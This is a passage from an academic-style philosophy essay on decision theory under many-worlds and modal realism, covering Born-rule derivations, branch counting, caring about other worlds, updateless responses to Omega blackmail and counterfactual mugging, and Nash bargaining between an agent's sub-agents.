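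The new reading makes one axiom harder to defend. Deutsch's original proof relied on measurement neutrality, the principle that an agent doesn't care how a device measures something, as long as the quantity, the initial state and the payoffs are the same. This looks harmless if a measurement has only one real outcome, but if all the outcomes are real, two devices that measure the same quantity can give the agent different numbers of successors. One device might measure a particle directly and produce two branches. Another might first link the particle to a second system with ten possible readings, and report "up" for seven of them and "down" for the other three. On a simple picture of branching, the second device gives the agent ten successors, seven of whom see "up". If she cares how many successors get each result, she has a reason to prefer one device to the other.

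Greaves accepts that calling this preference unreasonable would beg the question. She therefore no longer claims that the proof can persuade someone who rejects the Born rule, and instead uses it to show that caring about branches in proportion to their weight is a coherent policy. Wallace's later proof derives measurement neutrality instead of assuming it. But it relies on branching indifference, which someone who cares how many successors she has will also reject.

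Greaves's fallback is to treat the principle as basic, which she compares to ordinary concern for one's own future. Suppose a person's future self is just whoever will have the right causal and psychological connections to her. If we ask why those connections should matter to her now, Greaves thinks the only answer is evolutionary, that people who didn't look after such future selves tended to die out. Most of us care about our futures without a deeper justification, and Greaves suggests that caring more about high-weight successors doesn't need one either. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the policy is reasonable, not that someone with a different policy is making a mistake.

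### One branch, one vote

Suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays $100 if a spin measurement comes out "up", and the two outcomes have equal weight. If she counts every branch equally, the ticket is worth $50 to her before the measurement. She then learns that a machine in the winning branch will make a second measurement with nine possible outcomes, splitting that branch into nine, each with $100. The losing branch will remain one. She now values the ticket at $90 because she wins in nine of the ten branches, even though the winning branches' total weight is still 1/2.

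She should therefore be willing to pay up to $40 in advance to have the machine installed, although it won't make any of her successors richer. A machine in the losing branch would instead cut the ticket's value to $10. But once she has won, her successor has no reason to keep the winning branch's machine running and would switch it off to save a dollar. Diachronic consistency rules out this conflict. Wallace uses a smaller version of it, in which the winning branch splits in two and its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

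Wallace and Greaves make the more basic objection that the number of branches is not a real feature of the world. Branches separate gradually, and physicists can divide them more or less finely. Greaves points out that moving the boundaries slightly can greatly alter the number of "up" branches without changing their total weight.

*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that the complexity of counting branches doesn't help the case for weights. Turbulence makes a fluid's motion extremely complicated, but that doesn't make it easier to predict. Similarly, if the number of branches is hopelessly complicated, perhaps we should conclude that measurement results are unpredictable, instead of expecting them to follow the Born rule. This seems right as far as it goes, since the failure of one way of weighing branches isn't evidence for another. Still, weights have a practical advantage because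 an agent can usually work them out.

The philosopher Jake Khawaja gives a more recent defence of counting in *Conquering Mount Everett*. His rule concerns what someone should believe about which branch she is in, and he applies it when she observes the result. If the ticket holder looks right after the first measurement, there are two branches and she should be 50 percent confident that she has won. The later nine-way split makes no difference, because by then she knows the answer. But if she keeps her eyes closed until the machine has finished, there are ten branches and she should be 90 percent confident. Since she counts only once, her beliefs don't contradict each other over time.

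Khawaja's main argument is about accuracy. Let x be the confidence in winning that all ten successors have just before they look. A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance from the truth, which is (1 − x)² for a winner and x² for a loser. The total for the ten successors is

9(1 − x)² + x²

which is lowest when x is 0.9. At that point the total is 0.9, compared with 2.5 when x is 0.5. However, this sum gives each successor's error the same importance. If we weight the errors by branch weight, the total becomes ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is lowest when x is 0.5.

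Khawaja recognizes that the result depends on how the errors are added up, and he defends the unweighted sum. A person in a low-weight branch has the same kind of brain as a person in a high-weight branch and feels pain just as intensely. If pain is bad because of how it feels, he sees no reason why it should be less bad in a low-weight branch. He adds that people who follow the weights might have to accept agony for millions of low-weight successors in return for a benefit to a handful of high-weight ones. The first point seriously challenges the idea that weight measures importance, but the second is less persuasive because it assumes that we can count the successors.

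He replies that vagueness is no reason to abandon a rule, since the chances in some scientific theories may also be vague and we still base our expectations on them. If the share of winning branches lies between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on how we draw the boundaries, the agent can adopt that whole range as her degree of confidence. But if the range is very wide, as Greaves's point about boundaries suggests, it will give her little guidance. The rule also has the odd consequence that the ticket holder can make herself more confident that she has won by keeping her eyes closed for longer, even though the machine has no effect on who wins. Khawaja accepts this and compares it with other puzzles in which what a person should believe depends on when she finds something out.

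Saunders has tried to reconcile counting with the Born rule in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022). He divides the universe into branches of equal weight. An outcome of weight two thirds then has twice as many branches as an outcome of weight one third, so counting every branch equally leads to the same choices as weighting outcomes by the Born rule. Khawaja objects that branches are supposed to be parts of the universe that have stopped interfering with each other, and Saunders's equal-weight pieces need not match them. Saunders defends his method by arguing that under ordinary counting, an outcome's share of the count stays the same as its weight shrinks towards zero, then suddenly drops to zero when the weight reaches zero. Khawaja doesn't see why a rule about what to believe has to avoid such jumps.

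Whether equal concern for every branch conflicts with the Born rule therefore depends on what we count as one branch. If we divide branches as Saunders does, there is no conflict.

### Caring about how goods are spread across branches

An agent can reject branch counting and still disagree with Deutsch and Wallace. Suppose she will have one successor in each of two branches of equal weight. She can give one successor 100 units of well-being and the other nothing, or give each of them 49. The weighted totals are 50 and 49, so on the Deutsch-Wallace view she should choose the first option. But she may prefer the second because she doesn't want to leave either successor with nothing.

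Price argues that rationality can't rule out a preference like this. If both outcomes are real, there is an actual distribution of winners and losers across branches, and people can have preferences about it just as they can about anything else that exists. There is no such distribution if only one outcome will be real. He offers a few principles that someone with this preference might find attractive. For example, she might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum just so that others can do slightly better, but not object much to unequal good luck.

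A natural reply, which Wallace makes to Price, is that this is ordinary risk aversion. If the 100 and 49 were amounts of money, and the utility of money were its square root, the first option would be worth ½ × 10 = 5 and the second would be worth 7, so an agent maximising expected utility would choose 49 in each branch. An agent who is worried about her unlucky successors can give bad outcomes a much lower utility and good outcomes a slightly lower one, and then weight the branches as before.

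Wallace's method doesn't work for someone who refuses to accept a terrible outcome in any branch, however low its weight, in return for a small benefit elsewhere. He thinks this preference violates solution continuity, since it requires telling arbitrarily small weights apart from zero, which no physical agent could do. But he also says he needs continuity mainly to exclude infinite utilities, and that the theorem could probably be extended to allow them.

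The comparison with risk aversion also fails for a person who cares about the distribution itself, such as the rescuer with two plans. Each of her successors has an even chance of rescue whether she picks a plan or tosses the quantum coin, so changing the utility of being rescued can't give her a reason to prefer one option. But she may prefer one because she wants her successors to share the same fate or wants to be certain that some survive.

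Wallace discusses a similar case, suggested by the philosopher Adam Elga. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like one successor to study each. If the successor who got history would switch to physics if she could, the student's preferences violate diachronic consistency. If she wouldn't switch, Wallace says, then studying history after such a split is a different reward from simply studying history, and can have its own utility. The rescuer could likewise treat being saved along with everyone else as a different reward from being saved while others are lost.

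This protects the theorem, but it also means that an agent's reward in one branch includes facts about other branches, which is close to what Price wanted to allow. Wallace himself notes that decision theory could not be applied if the utility of every reward depended on its circumstances in this way.

Price replies that the axioms already assume that an agent values what happens inside each branch, which is the point in dispute, so they can't show that it is irrational to value something else. His analogy is a parent who prefers to leave all seven children the same amount.

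Price reports that Greaves replied, at a meeting in 2007, that the children are different people but an agent's successors are all her. We don't usually think it unjust for someone to give up an evening now for a better job later. Greaves has a point, but the analogy with a single life isn't exact, because the person who gives up her evening also gets the job, whereas the successor who eats the olives never gets the chocolate. In her 2004 paper, Greaves accepts that each successor is a continuation of Alice but not the same person as the other successor. Price thinks the issue is irrelevant in any case, because what matters to a choice is what the agent cares about when she makes it, whoever her successors are.

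Price also questions whether weight should matter at all. In a variation on his shark story, the clinic copies his whole body instead of only his leg, then takes a leg from the copy, who wakes up in another ward with no legs. Price finds this much worse than running a small risk of losing his own leg, and he feels no better imagining the other ward in a branch of very low weight. Low weight, unlike low probability, gives him no reason to think that the legless man won't exist. Greaves suggests that there is "less of" a low-weight successor, but Price doesn't see why her suffering should matter less if she is just as real.

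Price mentions the alternative of treating every outcome with nonzero weight as having some claim on the agent, without assigning numbers to the claims. This avoids the problem of counting branches, but it is hard to see how anyone could follow it in practice. Crossing a road leads to a serious injury in some branch, and so does staying at home. Someone who ignored weights completely could not call either one safer. Price concedes that his principles are far from a complete policy.

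Deutsch and Wallace have a good case that an agent should follow the branch weights if she cares only about what happens inside each successor branch and has no preferences about branching itself. It is much less clear that a rational agent must limit her concerns in this way.

### From successor branches to collateral branches

Garrabrant's rescuer asks why saving this world should matter more than saving another. The arguments about branch weight give us reason to care about many branches and a way to decide how much to care about each, but they cover only successor branches. The other worlds he has in mind include collateral ones, so these arguments don't fully answer him.

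Greaves's reason for caring about several branches is that they will contain continuations of the agent. After Alice measures a spin, the Alice who sees "up" and the Alice who sees "down" are both continuations of the original Alice, but neither is a continuation of the other. So the original Alice's reason to care about both of them doesn't give either one a reason to care about the other. Price thinks that a caring measure, if it works at all, should cover everyone an agent cares about in her future branches, not just her own successors. This extends her concern to more people, but still only to people in her future branches.

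The Deutsch-Wallace axioms don't fill the gap. State supervenience, for example, concerns the state in which an act leaves the agent's own branch. Diachronic consistency requires Alice's successors to agree with her, but they can do that without caring about both branches, even if she did. As we have seen, when an act affects only one branch and value adds up across branches, a person who cares about all the branches ranks her options in the same way as a person who cares only about her own. Alice's successors can therefore lose all interest in each other and still make every choice she would have wanted them to make.

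A predictor like Omega would change this. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is a quantum coin, so that heads and tails both occur, in branches of equal weight. Before the toss, the agent wants her tails successor to pay the $100, but if that successor cares only about her own branch, she will want to keep the money. Wallace's defence of diachronic consistency doesn't show that this conflict makes her preferences irrational, or that successors must keep their earlier concern for both branches. He argues that conflict at every split would make action impossible, but he tolerates occasional conflicts, such as the third glass of wine, and conflicts that need a predictor are rare.

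To get from many-worlds physics to equal concern for every branch, we need a further premise, which impartial ethics could supply. Suppose we think that a stranger's suffering matters just as much whether it happens nearby or in another country. If people in collateral branches are real, it is hard to see why a split in the past should make their suffering matter less. The case for equal concern would then rest on physics for the claim that these people exist and on ethics for the claim that they matter. The rescuer may already accept the ethical premise, since he wants lives saved wherever they can be. The gamer doesn't accept it, at least for video games, and many-worlds physics gives him no reason to.

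Many people reject impartial ethics in this form because they think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, or more to people they live among than to people they will never meet. Someone with this view could hold that she has special duties to people in her own branch, because they are the only ones she can help, harm or make promises to. She could still agree that lives in other branches have some value.

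Even an impartial agent has to decide how much a collateral branch counts. One option is the impartial caring weight defined earlier, which keeps the weights the branches had before they separated. Its advantage is that Alice's two successors agree about the relative importance of their branches. But Khawaja's point about pain also applies here. If a stranger's suffering matters because of how it feels, an impartial agent may wonder why it should matter half as much in a branch of half the weight. If she rejects the weights, she will need another way to compare branches, and counting collateral branches is no easier than counting branches in her future.

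## Can there be reason to care about worlds that do not exist?

If there is only one universe and Omega's coin lands tails, an agent that pays for the sake of the person who would have won the $10,000 is trying to help someone who doesn't exist. Philosophers were arguing about merely possible people decades before the Omega thought experiment appeared, but they started from the opposite assumption. They asked whether our actions would still matter if every possible world were real.

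### If every possible world is real

The philosopher David Lewis was a modal realist, which means he thought that every possible world is real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he held that possible worlds are concrete things, and that a claim is possible if and only if it is true at one of them. If a politician could have won an election that he lost, there is a world in which someone very like him, his counterpart, wins it. On this view, our own world is "actual" only in the sense that the place where we are standing is "here". Unlike Everett branches, Lewis's worlds don't split off from a shared past and don't have weights. Nothing in one world can affect another.

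In 1974 Robert Adams objected that modal realism makes it hard to explain what is wrong with doing evil. Whether you pull a drowning child out of a pond or walk on, a counterpart of yours in another world does the opposite with a similar child, so one child lives and one dies either way. Mark Heller pressed the objection in 2003 with a story about Roz, the only person who can rescue a particular child. Heller thinks it is obvious that Roz must rescue the child, and that any metaphysical theory on which she needn't is false.

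Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that the objection is a problem only for a very pure utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total good wherever it is and whoever gets it. Nobody can change that total, because the worlds include every possibility whatever we do. But Roz needn't care about the total. She can want this child to live and want not to be someone who lets children drown. Both desires are about herself and her own world, and her choice determines whether she satisfies them. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes his remark that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough". He suspected that even this ethics was too universalistic, since it could betray our particular affections.

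In other words, Lewis gives Roz local preferences, which can be completely unselfish. His reply does not work for an impartial person like Garrabrant's rescuer. Fischer (2017), in *The Moral Objection to Modal Realism*, limits his defence of Lewis in a similar way, arguing that the objection gives people who share Lewis's moral outlook no reason to reject modal realism.

Heller's method is also open to question. *Deriving an 'is' from an 'ought'* (2024) uses his argument as an example of drawing a conclusion about what exists from a premise about what we ought to do, and rejects all such arguments. That seems too strict as a general rule, but it is odd to think that Roz could find out how many worlds there are by considering what she ought to do. The philosopher Kristie Miller takes Heller's argument as a sign that what we ought to do may depend on speculative metaphysics, for which there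 is little or no scientific evidence.

*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (2022) offers a defence that an impartial person could use too. In Newcomb's problem, someone can take either an opaque box or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. Leaving the $1,000 is good evidence that the million is there. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both gets her an extra $1,000 either way. Lewis would have taken both, as would most philosophers who write about the problem. Roz is in a similar position, because her choice is evidence about what a counterpart does but has no effect on it.

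| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart walks on |
|---|---|---|
| Roz saves the child | Two saved | One saved |
| Roz walks on | One saved | None saved |

In both columns, one more child survives if Roz acts. The same reasoning removed the caring weights from choices that affect only one world, and it applies however much Roz cares about other worlds.

The difficulty is that the table includes outcomes that a modal realist thinks could not occur. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might have filled the box or left it empty, but Lewis's worlds necessarily contain every possibility, so there was never a chance that all of Roz's counterparts would save the child. The paper handles this with impossible worlds, which it builds from sets of propositions that may contradict each other. An impossible world where Roz's act leaves her counterpart's act unchanged is more like reality than one where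 it changes that act, because the second requires a connection between worlds that by definition have none. So if Roz saves the child, no child in another world dies who would otherwise have lived.

I don't think this would satisfy someone who cares only about the total, because the total is the same whatever Roz does. She learns from her choice only which of two equally real women she is. Lewis's own reply is safer, and it also shows that a person can believe in other worlds without caring about them. Some writers on decision theory have defended roughly the reverse, that an agent can care about other worlds without believing they are real.

 

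### Probability as a measure of care

That reversal starts from the question of what probabilities mean. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai treats them as weights on complete histories of the world and considers four possible meanings for those weights.

| What is real | What a world's probability measures | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| One world | How strongly the agent believes that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and the agent knows nothing about how that came about |
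| All worlds | How strongly the agent believes that this world is its own | Before the agent observes anything, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All worlds, some more than others | How real the world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All worlds | How much the agent cares about the world | The weights are still arbitrary, but values may be allowed to be |

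The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many possible worlds. If each had the same weight, the total would be either zero or infinite, but probabilities have to add up to 1.

Dai's main concern is that the starting weights should describe an agent that has seen nothing, yet any particular set of weights seems to contain information. One popular proposal favours simple worlds by giving each world the probability that a computer fed random bits would produce it. A program n bits long has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a world whose program is ten bits shorter than another's counts for about a thousand times as much. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for "a universe full of unicorns", that universe would be very simple, and an agent that has seen nothing has no grounds for choosing a different language.

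Dai argues that we could trust evolution to have given us sensible starting weights only if it had worked roughly like a learner updating on evidence, and such a learner would have needed starting weights too. He therefore leans towards the last account in the table, since we already accept that people may value different things without being able to justify their values. This account is close to Greaves's caring measure for Everett branches, except that nothing determines its weights the way physics determines hers.

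This account works because expected utility multiplies each world's probability by its utility, and only the product affects what an agent chooses. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $1 if a coin lands heads and $9 if it lands tails. She may care equally about both cases and think heads is 90 percent likely, or she may think both are equally likely and care nine times as much about what happens after heads. Either way, she would make the same bets on this toss.

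Garrabrant uses a coin like this in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. It lands heads 90 percent of the time, which he takes to mean that he cares nine times as much about the futures with heads as about those with tails. He stresses that he isn't hoping for heads. He would rather have a dollar in the futures with heads than in the others.

A commenter on his post describes a case in which a probability may be nothing more than a guide to choices. Whenever a fair coin lands tails, the person who tossed it splits into nine copies. Suppose that each copy who sees tails wins $1, and the copies pool their winnings. She should then be willing to stake up to $9 on tails, as if its probability were 90 percent. If only one copy gets paid, she should stake no more than $1, as if it were 50 percent. The commenter thinks that once she knows how to bet under each arrangement, there is no further question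 about how confident she should be of seeing tails.

### Would belief become a matter of taste?

Readers of Dai's post soon objected that if probabilities express only how much an agent cares about each possible world, a creationist and an atheist seem to differ only in taste, because a god created everything in some of those worlds. One commenter asked why he shouldn't then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, with all the weight on worlds where everything works out for him.

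Dai answered that people can't choose their weights to suit themselves, just as they can't get what they want by changing their utility function to give everything infinite utility. He asked the commenter to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If the commenter still wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets, he already cares about the worlds where the tickets lose. Dai attributed actual wishful thinking to evolution, which gave us brains that reward us for expecting good things even when we have reasoned badly. In his view, a wishful thinker has the same prior as everyone else but has miscalculated what follows from it.

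The commenter wasn't wholly convinced. He had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it hadn't worked, which he took as evidence about the kind of world he was in. But his memories fit equally well with a world where wishes start coming true tomorrow. To dismiss that world, he needs a prior that favours simpler worlds, and he and Dai were arguing about whether anything makes that prior correct.

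Suppose a woman cares almost exclusively about worlds where her ticket wins, and she spends her savings on it. In a world where it loses, she is ruined. By her earlier standards she made no mistake, because she hardly cared about that world, but now she has to live in it. Someone who loses an ordinary good bet can say that the odds were in their favour, whereas she can say only that she used to care more about other worlds. It is hard to believe that there was nothing wrong with her decision.

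Garrabrant tries to leave more room for error. People want some things for their own sake and others as a means, and he divides beliefs in a similar way. An agent doesn't derive its terminal beliefs, such as a basic preference for simple explanations, from anything else. It holds instrumental beliefs because it thinks its terminal beliefs imply them, and it can be wrong about that. Someone who thinks Garrabrant's coin is fair probably reasons that coins tend to behave as they have in the past. Garrabrant says this person has overlooked that he chose the coin for a thought experiment, so the belief is mistaken even by the person's own standards.

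This distinction covers many ordinary disagreements. If a creationist and a geologist both prefer simple explanations, at least one of them has made a mistake in getting from that preference to a belief about the age of the Earth. But the distinction doesn't help when two people differ in their terminal beliefs. One reply in the discussion accepts that someone with a consistent idea of God who cares only about universes where God exists should act as though God exists, and isn't objectively wrong.

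The distinction also seems to miss a common kind of error. Suppose someone picks up a normal-looking coin in the street and has no reason to suspect that it is biased. Her belief that it is fair follows correctly from her terminal beliefs and everything she has seen. If the coin is weighted, we would ordinarily say she is wrong about it, although she has reasoned perfectly. Garrabrant's definition doesn't count her belief as a mistake.

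Even people who agree that the starting weights are partly arbitrary may resist describing them as care. A farmer who expects the sun to rise tomorrow isn't especially concerned for worlds with sunrises. She has standards for learning from the past, which she may be unable to prove correct. She may be unable to prove her values correct either, but that doesn't make her standards a kind of value. Dai's account shows that we can treat prior probabilities as caring weights without changing any decision, but it doesn't show that they are caring weights.

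### Refusing blackmail that has already begun

The LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* asks more directly whether an agent can act for the sake of worlds it doesn't think are real. In its blackmail example, Omega knows an embarrassing secret about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, and it would have made the threat only if it predicted that you would pay.

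*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a theory on which you should refuse. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, given that a predictor may have worked out the same function. The post treats this theory and UDT as similar enough to be interchangeable for its purposes.

Refusing is a good policy if Omega predicts accurately enough. Suppose publication would be as bad for you as losing $1,000, and Omega's predictions are right 99 percent of the time. If you would pay the $100, you will face the threat 99 percent of the time and lose $99 on average. If you would refuse, Omega will threaten you only when it makes a mistake, and you will lose $10 on average. But if Omega is right only 60 percent of the time, payers lose $60 on average and refusers lose $400. At that accuracy,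 refusing is the better policy only if publication would be less bad for you than losing $150.

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that you should make yourself into a refuser beforehand if you can. They disagree about whether you should refuse when the threat has already arrived and you have never thought about it before. The post also describes an AI that Omega blackmails as soon as it exists, before it can commit itself to anything. Either agent loses $1,000 by refusing and $100 by paying. They may accept that refusers do better in general and still ask how that helps them now. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by an academic decision theorist, calls it "standard lore" that being irrational is sometimes better, and gives blackmail as its first example.

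The post argues that refusing at this point makes sense only if we add a metaphysical claim, and it describes three that would work. Perhaps other branches of reality exist, and refusing can prevent you from being blackmailed there. Perhaps there is only one reality, but refusing makes the threat never have happened, so that something else turns out to have been real all along. Or perhaps you are, strictly speaking, the abstract computation that your brain carries out rather than a physical person, and its answer determines whether Omega makes the threat. The author finds such ideas plausible but thinks most people don't accept them, and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares present their theory as though it needed no metaphysics.

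One commenter corrected the account of other branches, pointing out that a branch without blackmail has nothing for your refusal to prevent. On this commenter's view, refusing instead makes the branches without blackmail "exist more" and your own exist less. This differs from counterfactual mugging, where heads and tails each have a probability of one half whatever the agent does, and paying only changes who has the money. So caring about the unthreatened version of yourself isn't enough reason to refuse. You also have to think that your choice can affect whether your present situation exists.

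In a footnote, the author mentions a further option of caring about other realities without claiming that they are real. The author dismisses this as "a formal trick", arguing that nobody would care about something they didn't feel was real in some way.

As a claim about human psychology, this is plausible but not obviously true. A driver who brakes just in time to miss a child may be shaken for days by an accident that didn't happen. Some of his distress is concern about the real world, where he may drive carelessly again, but perhaps not all of it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that such a preference would be irrational. But the option won't persuade anyone who doesn't already have the preference. If you don't care about an unreal world in which Omega left you alone, learning that you could consistently care about it gives you no reason to lose $1,000.

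Dai commented that his first post on UDT had left the metaphysics open. The post described an agent that cares what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, and it suggested taking seriously the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure physically exists. But Dai had also allowed that we might simply have preferences about mathematical structures, whether or not they physically exist, which is the option the footnote rejects.

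The post sets aside cases where Omega predicts your choice by running a detailed simulation of you, because you might be the simulation, and refusing would then prevent the real threat by ordinary causation. A footnote considers the suggestion that a crude simulation would do just as well, because your simple decision procedure would still be running in Omega's model. The author objects that you are having a full range of experiences and can be almost certain that they are happening. To get the same answer as the functional theory, you would have to treat even that as an open question. One commenter replied that this is not so radical, because an agent can be confident that its experiences are real and still leave that information out when it chooses a policy.

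### Folding in poker

Several commenters thought the post mistook a method of choosing for a metaphysical claim. One said that a person with normal views about reality might judge an act by whether it belongs to the most successful strategy. Another compared the disagreement to mathematics, where people can use numbers without believing in a realm of abstract objects. The author conceded that even ordinary probabilities may be slightly metaphysical, but thought making one's own reality impossible was about a hundred times more metaphysical.

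The most concrete reply used an example from poker. A good player sometimes rolls dice to decide whether to fold or raise, because opponents would exploit her if she always raised. Suppose the dice tell her to fold a hand when raising would have a better expected result. The commenter said she should fold, and that nobody thinks she needs a theory of alternate realities to do so. She folds because folding is part of her equilibrium strategy. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The commenter saw no real difference between this and refusing to pay Omega.

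The author answered that poker players meet again, so a player has ordinary reasons to commit to a strategy or build a reputation. The commenter then changed the example to a single game against an alien who will leave at the speed of light and never meet another human. He said game theorists would still tell the player to use the equilibrium strategy and fold when the dice roll requires it. The author replied that, if so, they are wrong and have been misled by how familiar poker is.

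Neither of them mentions that, at equilibrium, folding because of the dice roll costs the player nothing on average. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and her opponent bets another $100. At equilibrium, he is bluffing a third of the time. If she calls, she wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, for an average of zero, which is the same as she gets by folding. At any equilibrium, the options a player mixes between have equal expected payoffs, because a player who expected to do better with one option would have no reason to mix it with another. If her opponent bluffs more often than this, calling is better, but then following the dice is no longer her best response.

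So the poker player doesn't make the sacrifice that the commenter's argument requires. Someone who refuses to pay Omega ends up $900 worse off than if they had paid. Demski and Garrabrant's card game is a closer match, since Alice loses 25 cents by hiding a low card she has already seen. But whether she should hide it after seeing it is just as controversial as whether to refuse blackmail, so the example can't settle the argument.

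The author is right that the success of refusers doesn't by itself give someone a reason to refuse if they already face the threat, believe that only this world is real and care only about what happens in it. A further premise is needed, but it need not be metaphysical. A defender of UDT can treat it as a basic principle of rationality that a rational agent carries out the policy that looked best from its prior. Someone can accept this principle while believing in a single ordinary universe. People who accept decision-tree separability will reject it, and may find it no more attractive than the claim that refusing changes the past.

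### Worlds where arithmetic is different

The case for caring about the other outcome becomes much harder to make when that outcome was never possible. Suppose Omega replaces the coin, which could have landed either way, with the twentieth decimal digit of pi. Neither Omega nor the agent has worked out the digit. If it is odd, Omega will pay $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over $100 had it been even. Before anyone does the calculation, odd and even seem equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, as before. They then work out that the digit is 6, and Omega asks for the $100.

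No Everett branch contains an agent who won this bet, because pi has the same digits in every branch. Lewis's worlds don't contain one either, since they include only what is possible. Dai makes the same point in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. He says that if all possible worlds exist, it makes some sense for an agent to keep giving weight to those it doesn't observe, but that it seems to make no sense to say impossible worlds exist too. He adds that the early versions of UDT update on logical facts, and that he is not very satisfied with the later attempt to change this.

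Interpreting probabilities as measures of how much we care about worlds also causes a problem here. A commenter asked Garrabrant whether he cares about worlds where the 10,000th digit of pi is 3 as much as about worlds where it is 7. Before doing the calculation, we would give each digit a probability of one tenth. But if the digit is 7, it is 7 in every world, just as 1 + 1 = 2 in every world. We would then have to care about the worlds where the digit is 7 only a tenth as much as the worlds where 1 + 1 = 2, even though they are the same worlds.

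Garrabrant answered that uncertainty about logic still gets ordinary probabilities, and that only uncertainty about which universe we are in becomes a matter of how much we care about each one. He was open to the idea that logically inconsistent universes might exist, and would treat them like the others if they did. This avoids the contradiction but makes the view less appealing, because if we need ordinary probabilities for the digits of pi anyway, we could presumably use them for coins as well.

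It is also unclear what would happen in a world where the digit was odd. Suppose it is 7 and the rest of arithmetic is unchanged. Anyone there who calculates the digit will still get 6, so 6 = 7. Subtracting 6 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by 10,000 gives 0 = 10,000. Omega's prize would then be worth both $10,000 and nothing. To avoid this, we would have to stop people in that world from drawing certain conclusions, and we would need a way to decide which.

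A draft report by Martín Soto describes the problem from Omega's perspective. To predict what an agent would do if a coin had landed differently, Omega can imagine showing it the other result without contradiction. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead, the agent might calculate the digit in its head and notice that Omega's is wrong. Omega would have to tamper with the agent's reasoning to prevent this, and there is no principled way to say which part of a mind computes one digit of pi.

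The post suggests a way to do without impossible worlds. Perhaps an agent that has just found the digit to be even should allow that it may have made a mistake. It might be a version of itself in somebody's calculation, wrongly convinced that the digit is even, while in reality the digit is odd and its willingness to pay earns $10,000. Every world it considers would then be possible. If e is the probability of such a mistake, paying is worthwhile when 10,000e is more than 100(1 − e), that is, when e is above about 1 percent. An agent that has worked out the digit once in a hurry might well pay for this reason. But e falls each time it checks its work, and after a few checks it should keep its money, whereas a fully updateless agent would pay however many times it had checked.

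Before doing the calculation, the agent would have agreed to the bet because it didn't know the digit and the bet was a good one given what it knew. This explanation doesn't require belief in impossible worlds. Once the agent knows the digit, no possible world contains a winner who would benefit from its payment, so if it still pays, it can only be because it would have agreed to the bet before it knew.

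## How should an agent divide its time between local and nonlocal desires?

In Garrabrant's example, two parts of a person share one evening. The rescuer makes up two thirds of the person and wants to save the world, while the gamer makes up one third and wants to play video games. The rescuer first proposes taking the whole evening because it is the larger part, but this leaves the gamer with nothing, and the arrangement doesn't last. They bargain instead and agree to spend two thirds of the time on saving the world and one third on video games.

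The rescuer then has another idea. Some worlds are easier to save than others, so the person could check how much difference their efforts are likely to make. If they can do an unusual amount of good, they should spend all their time saving the world, and otherwise they can play. This would save more worlds and also allow more gaming overall. Garrabrant thinks that people with unusual opportunities have a reason to work harder, but that this plan ignores the fact that the gamer's preference is local.

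### Nash bargaining

The bargaining rule that John Nash proposed in 1950 selects the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is how much better it does under the agreement than at the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), one agreement gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them gains of 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 either way, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule selects the more equal agreement.

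When some parties have more power than others, each gain is raised to the power of that party's bargaining weight before multiplying. Let p be the share of time the person spends on saving the world, and suppose that without an agreement they would neither save anything nor play any games. The rule then maximises

p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3)

The weighted product p^(2/3)(1 − p)^(1/3) is highest when its cube, p²(1 − p), is highest, at p = 2/3. Each sub-agent therefore gets a share of the time equal to its power. A weighted sum of their utilities, (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p), is instead highest at p = 1, where the gamer gets no time.

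For parties with equal power, Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Changing the units in which we measure a party's utility makes no difference.
- No other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else. Economists call this Pareto optimality.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an agreement that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change which one they choose.

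The condition about units protects the gamer. Garrabrant multiplies the rescuer's utility by 10 to the power of 10^100, to represent how much is at stake across many worlds. In a weighted sum, this would outweigh any amount of gaming. In the Nash product, it multiplies every agreement's score by the same amount, so the best agreement doesn't change, and the gamer keeps a third of the time however many lives are at stake. Some people will consider this a serious fault, since a trillion lives seem to matter more than an evening's entertainment. Under Nash bargaining, the stakes could affect the split only by changing how much power each sub-agent has.

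Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, defends Nash bargaining as a sensible default when we have no principled way to compare how much different parties benefit. Suppose we know each party's weight and the zero point of its utility, but not the right units. Garrabrant shows that we can choose units so that the Nash agreement maximizes weighted total utility and also makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. A utilitarian and an egalitarian could then accept the same agreement. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* argues that this compromise is biased toward the utilitarian side.

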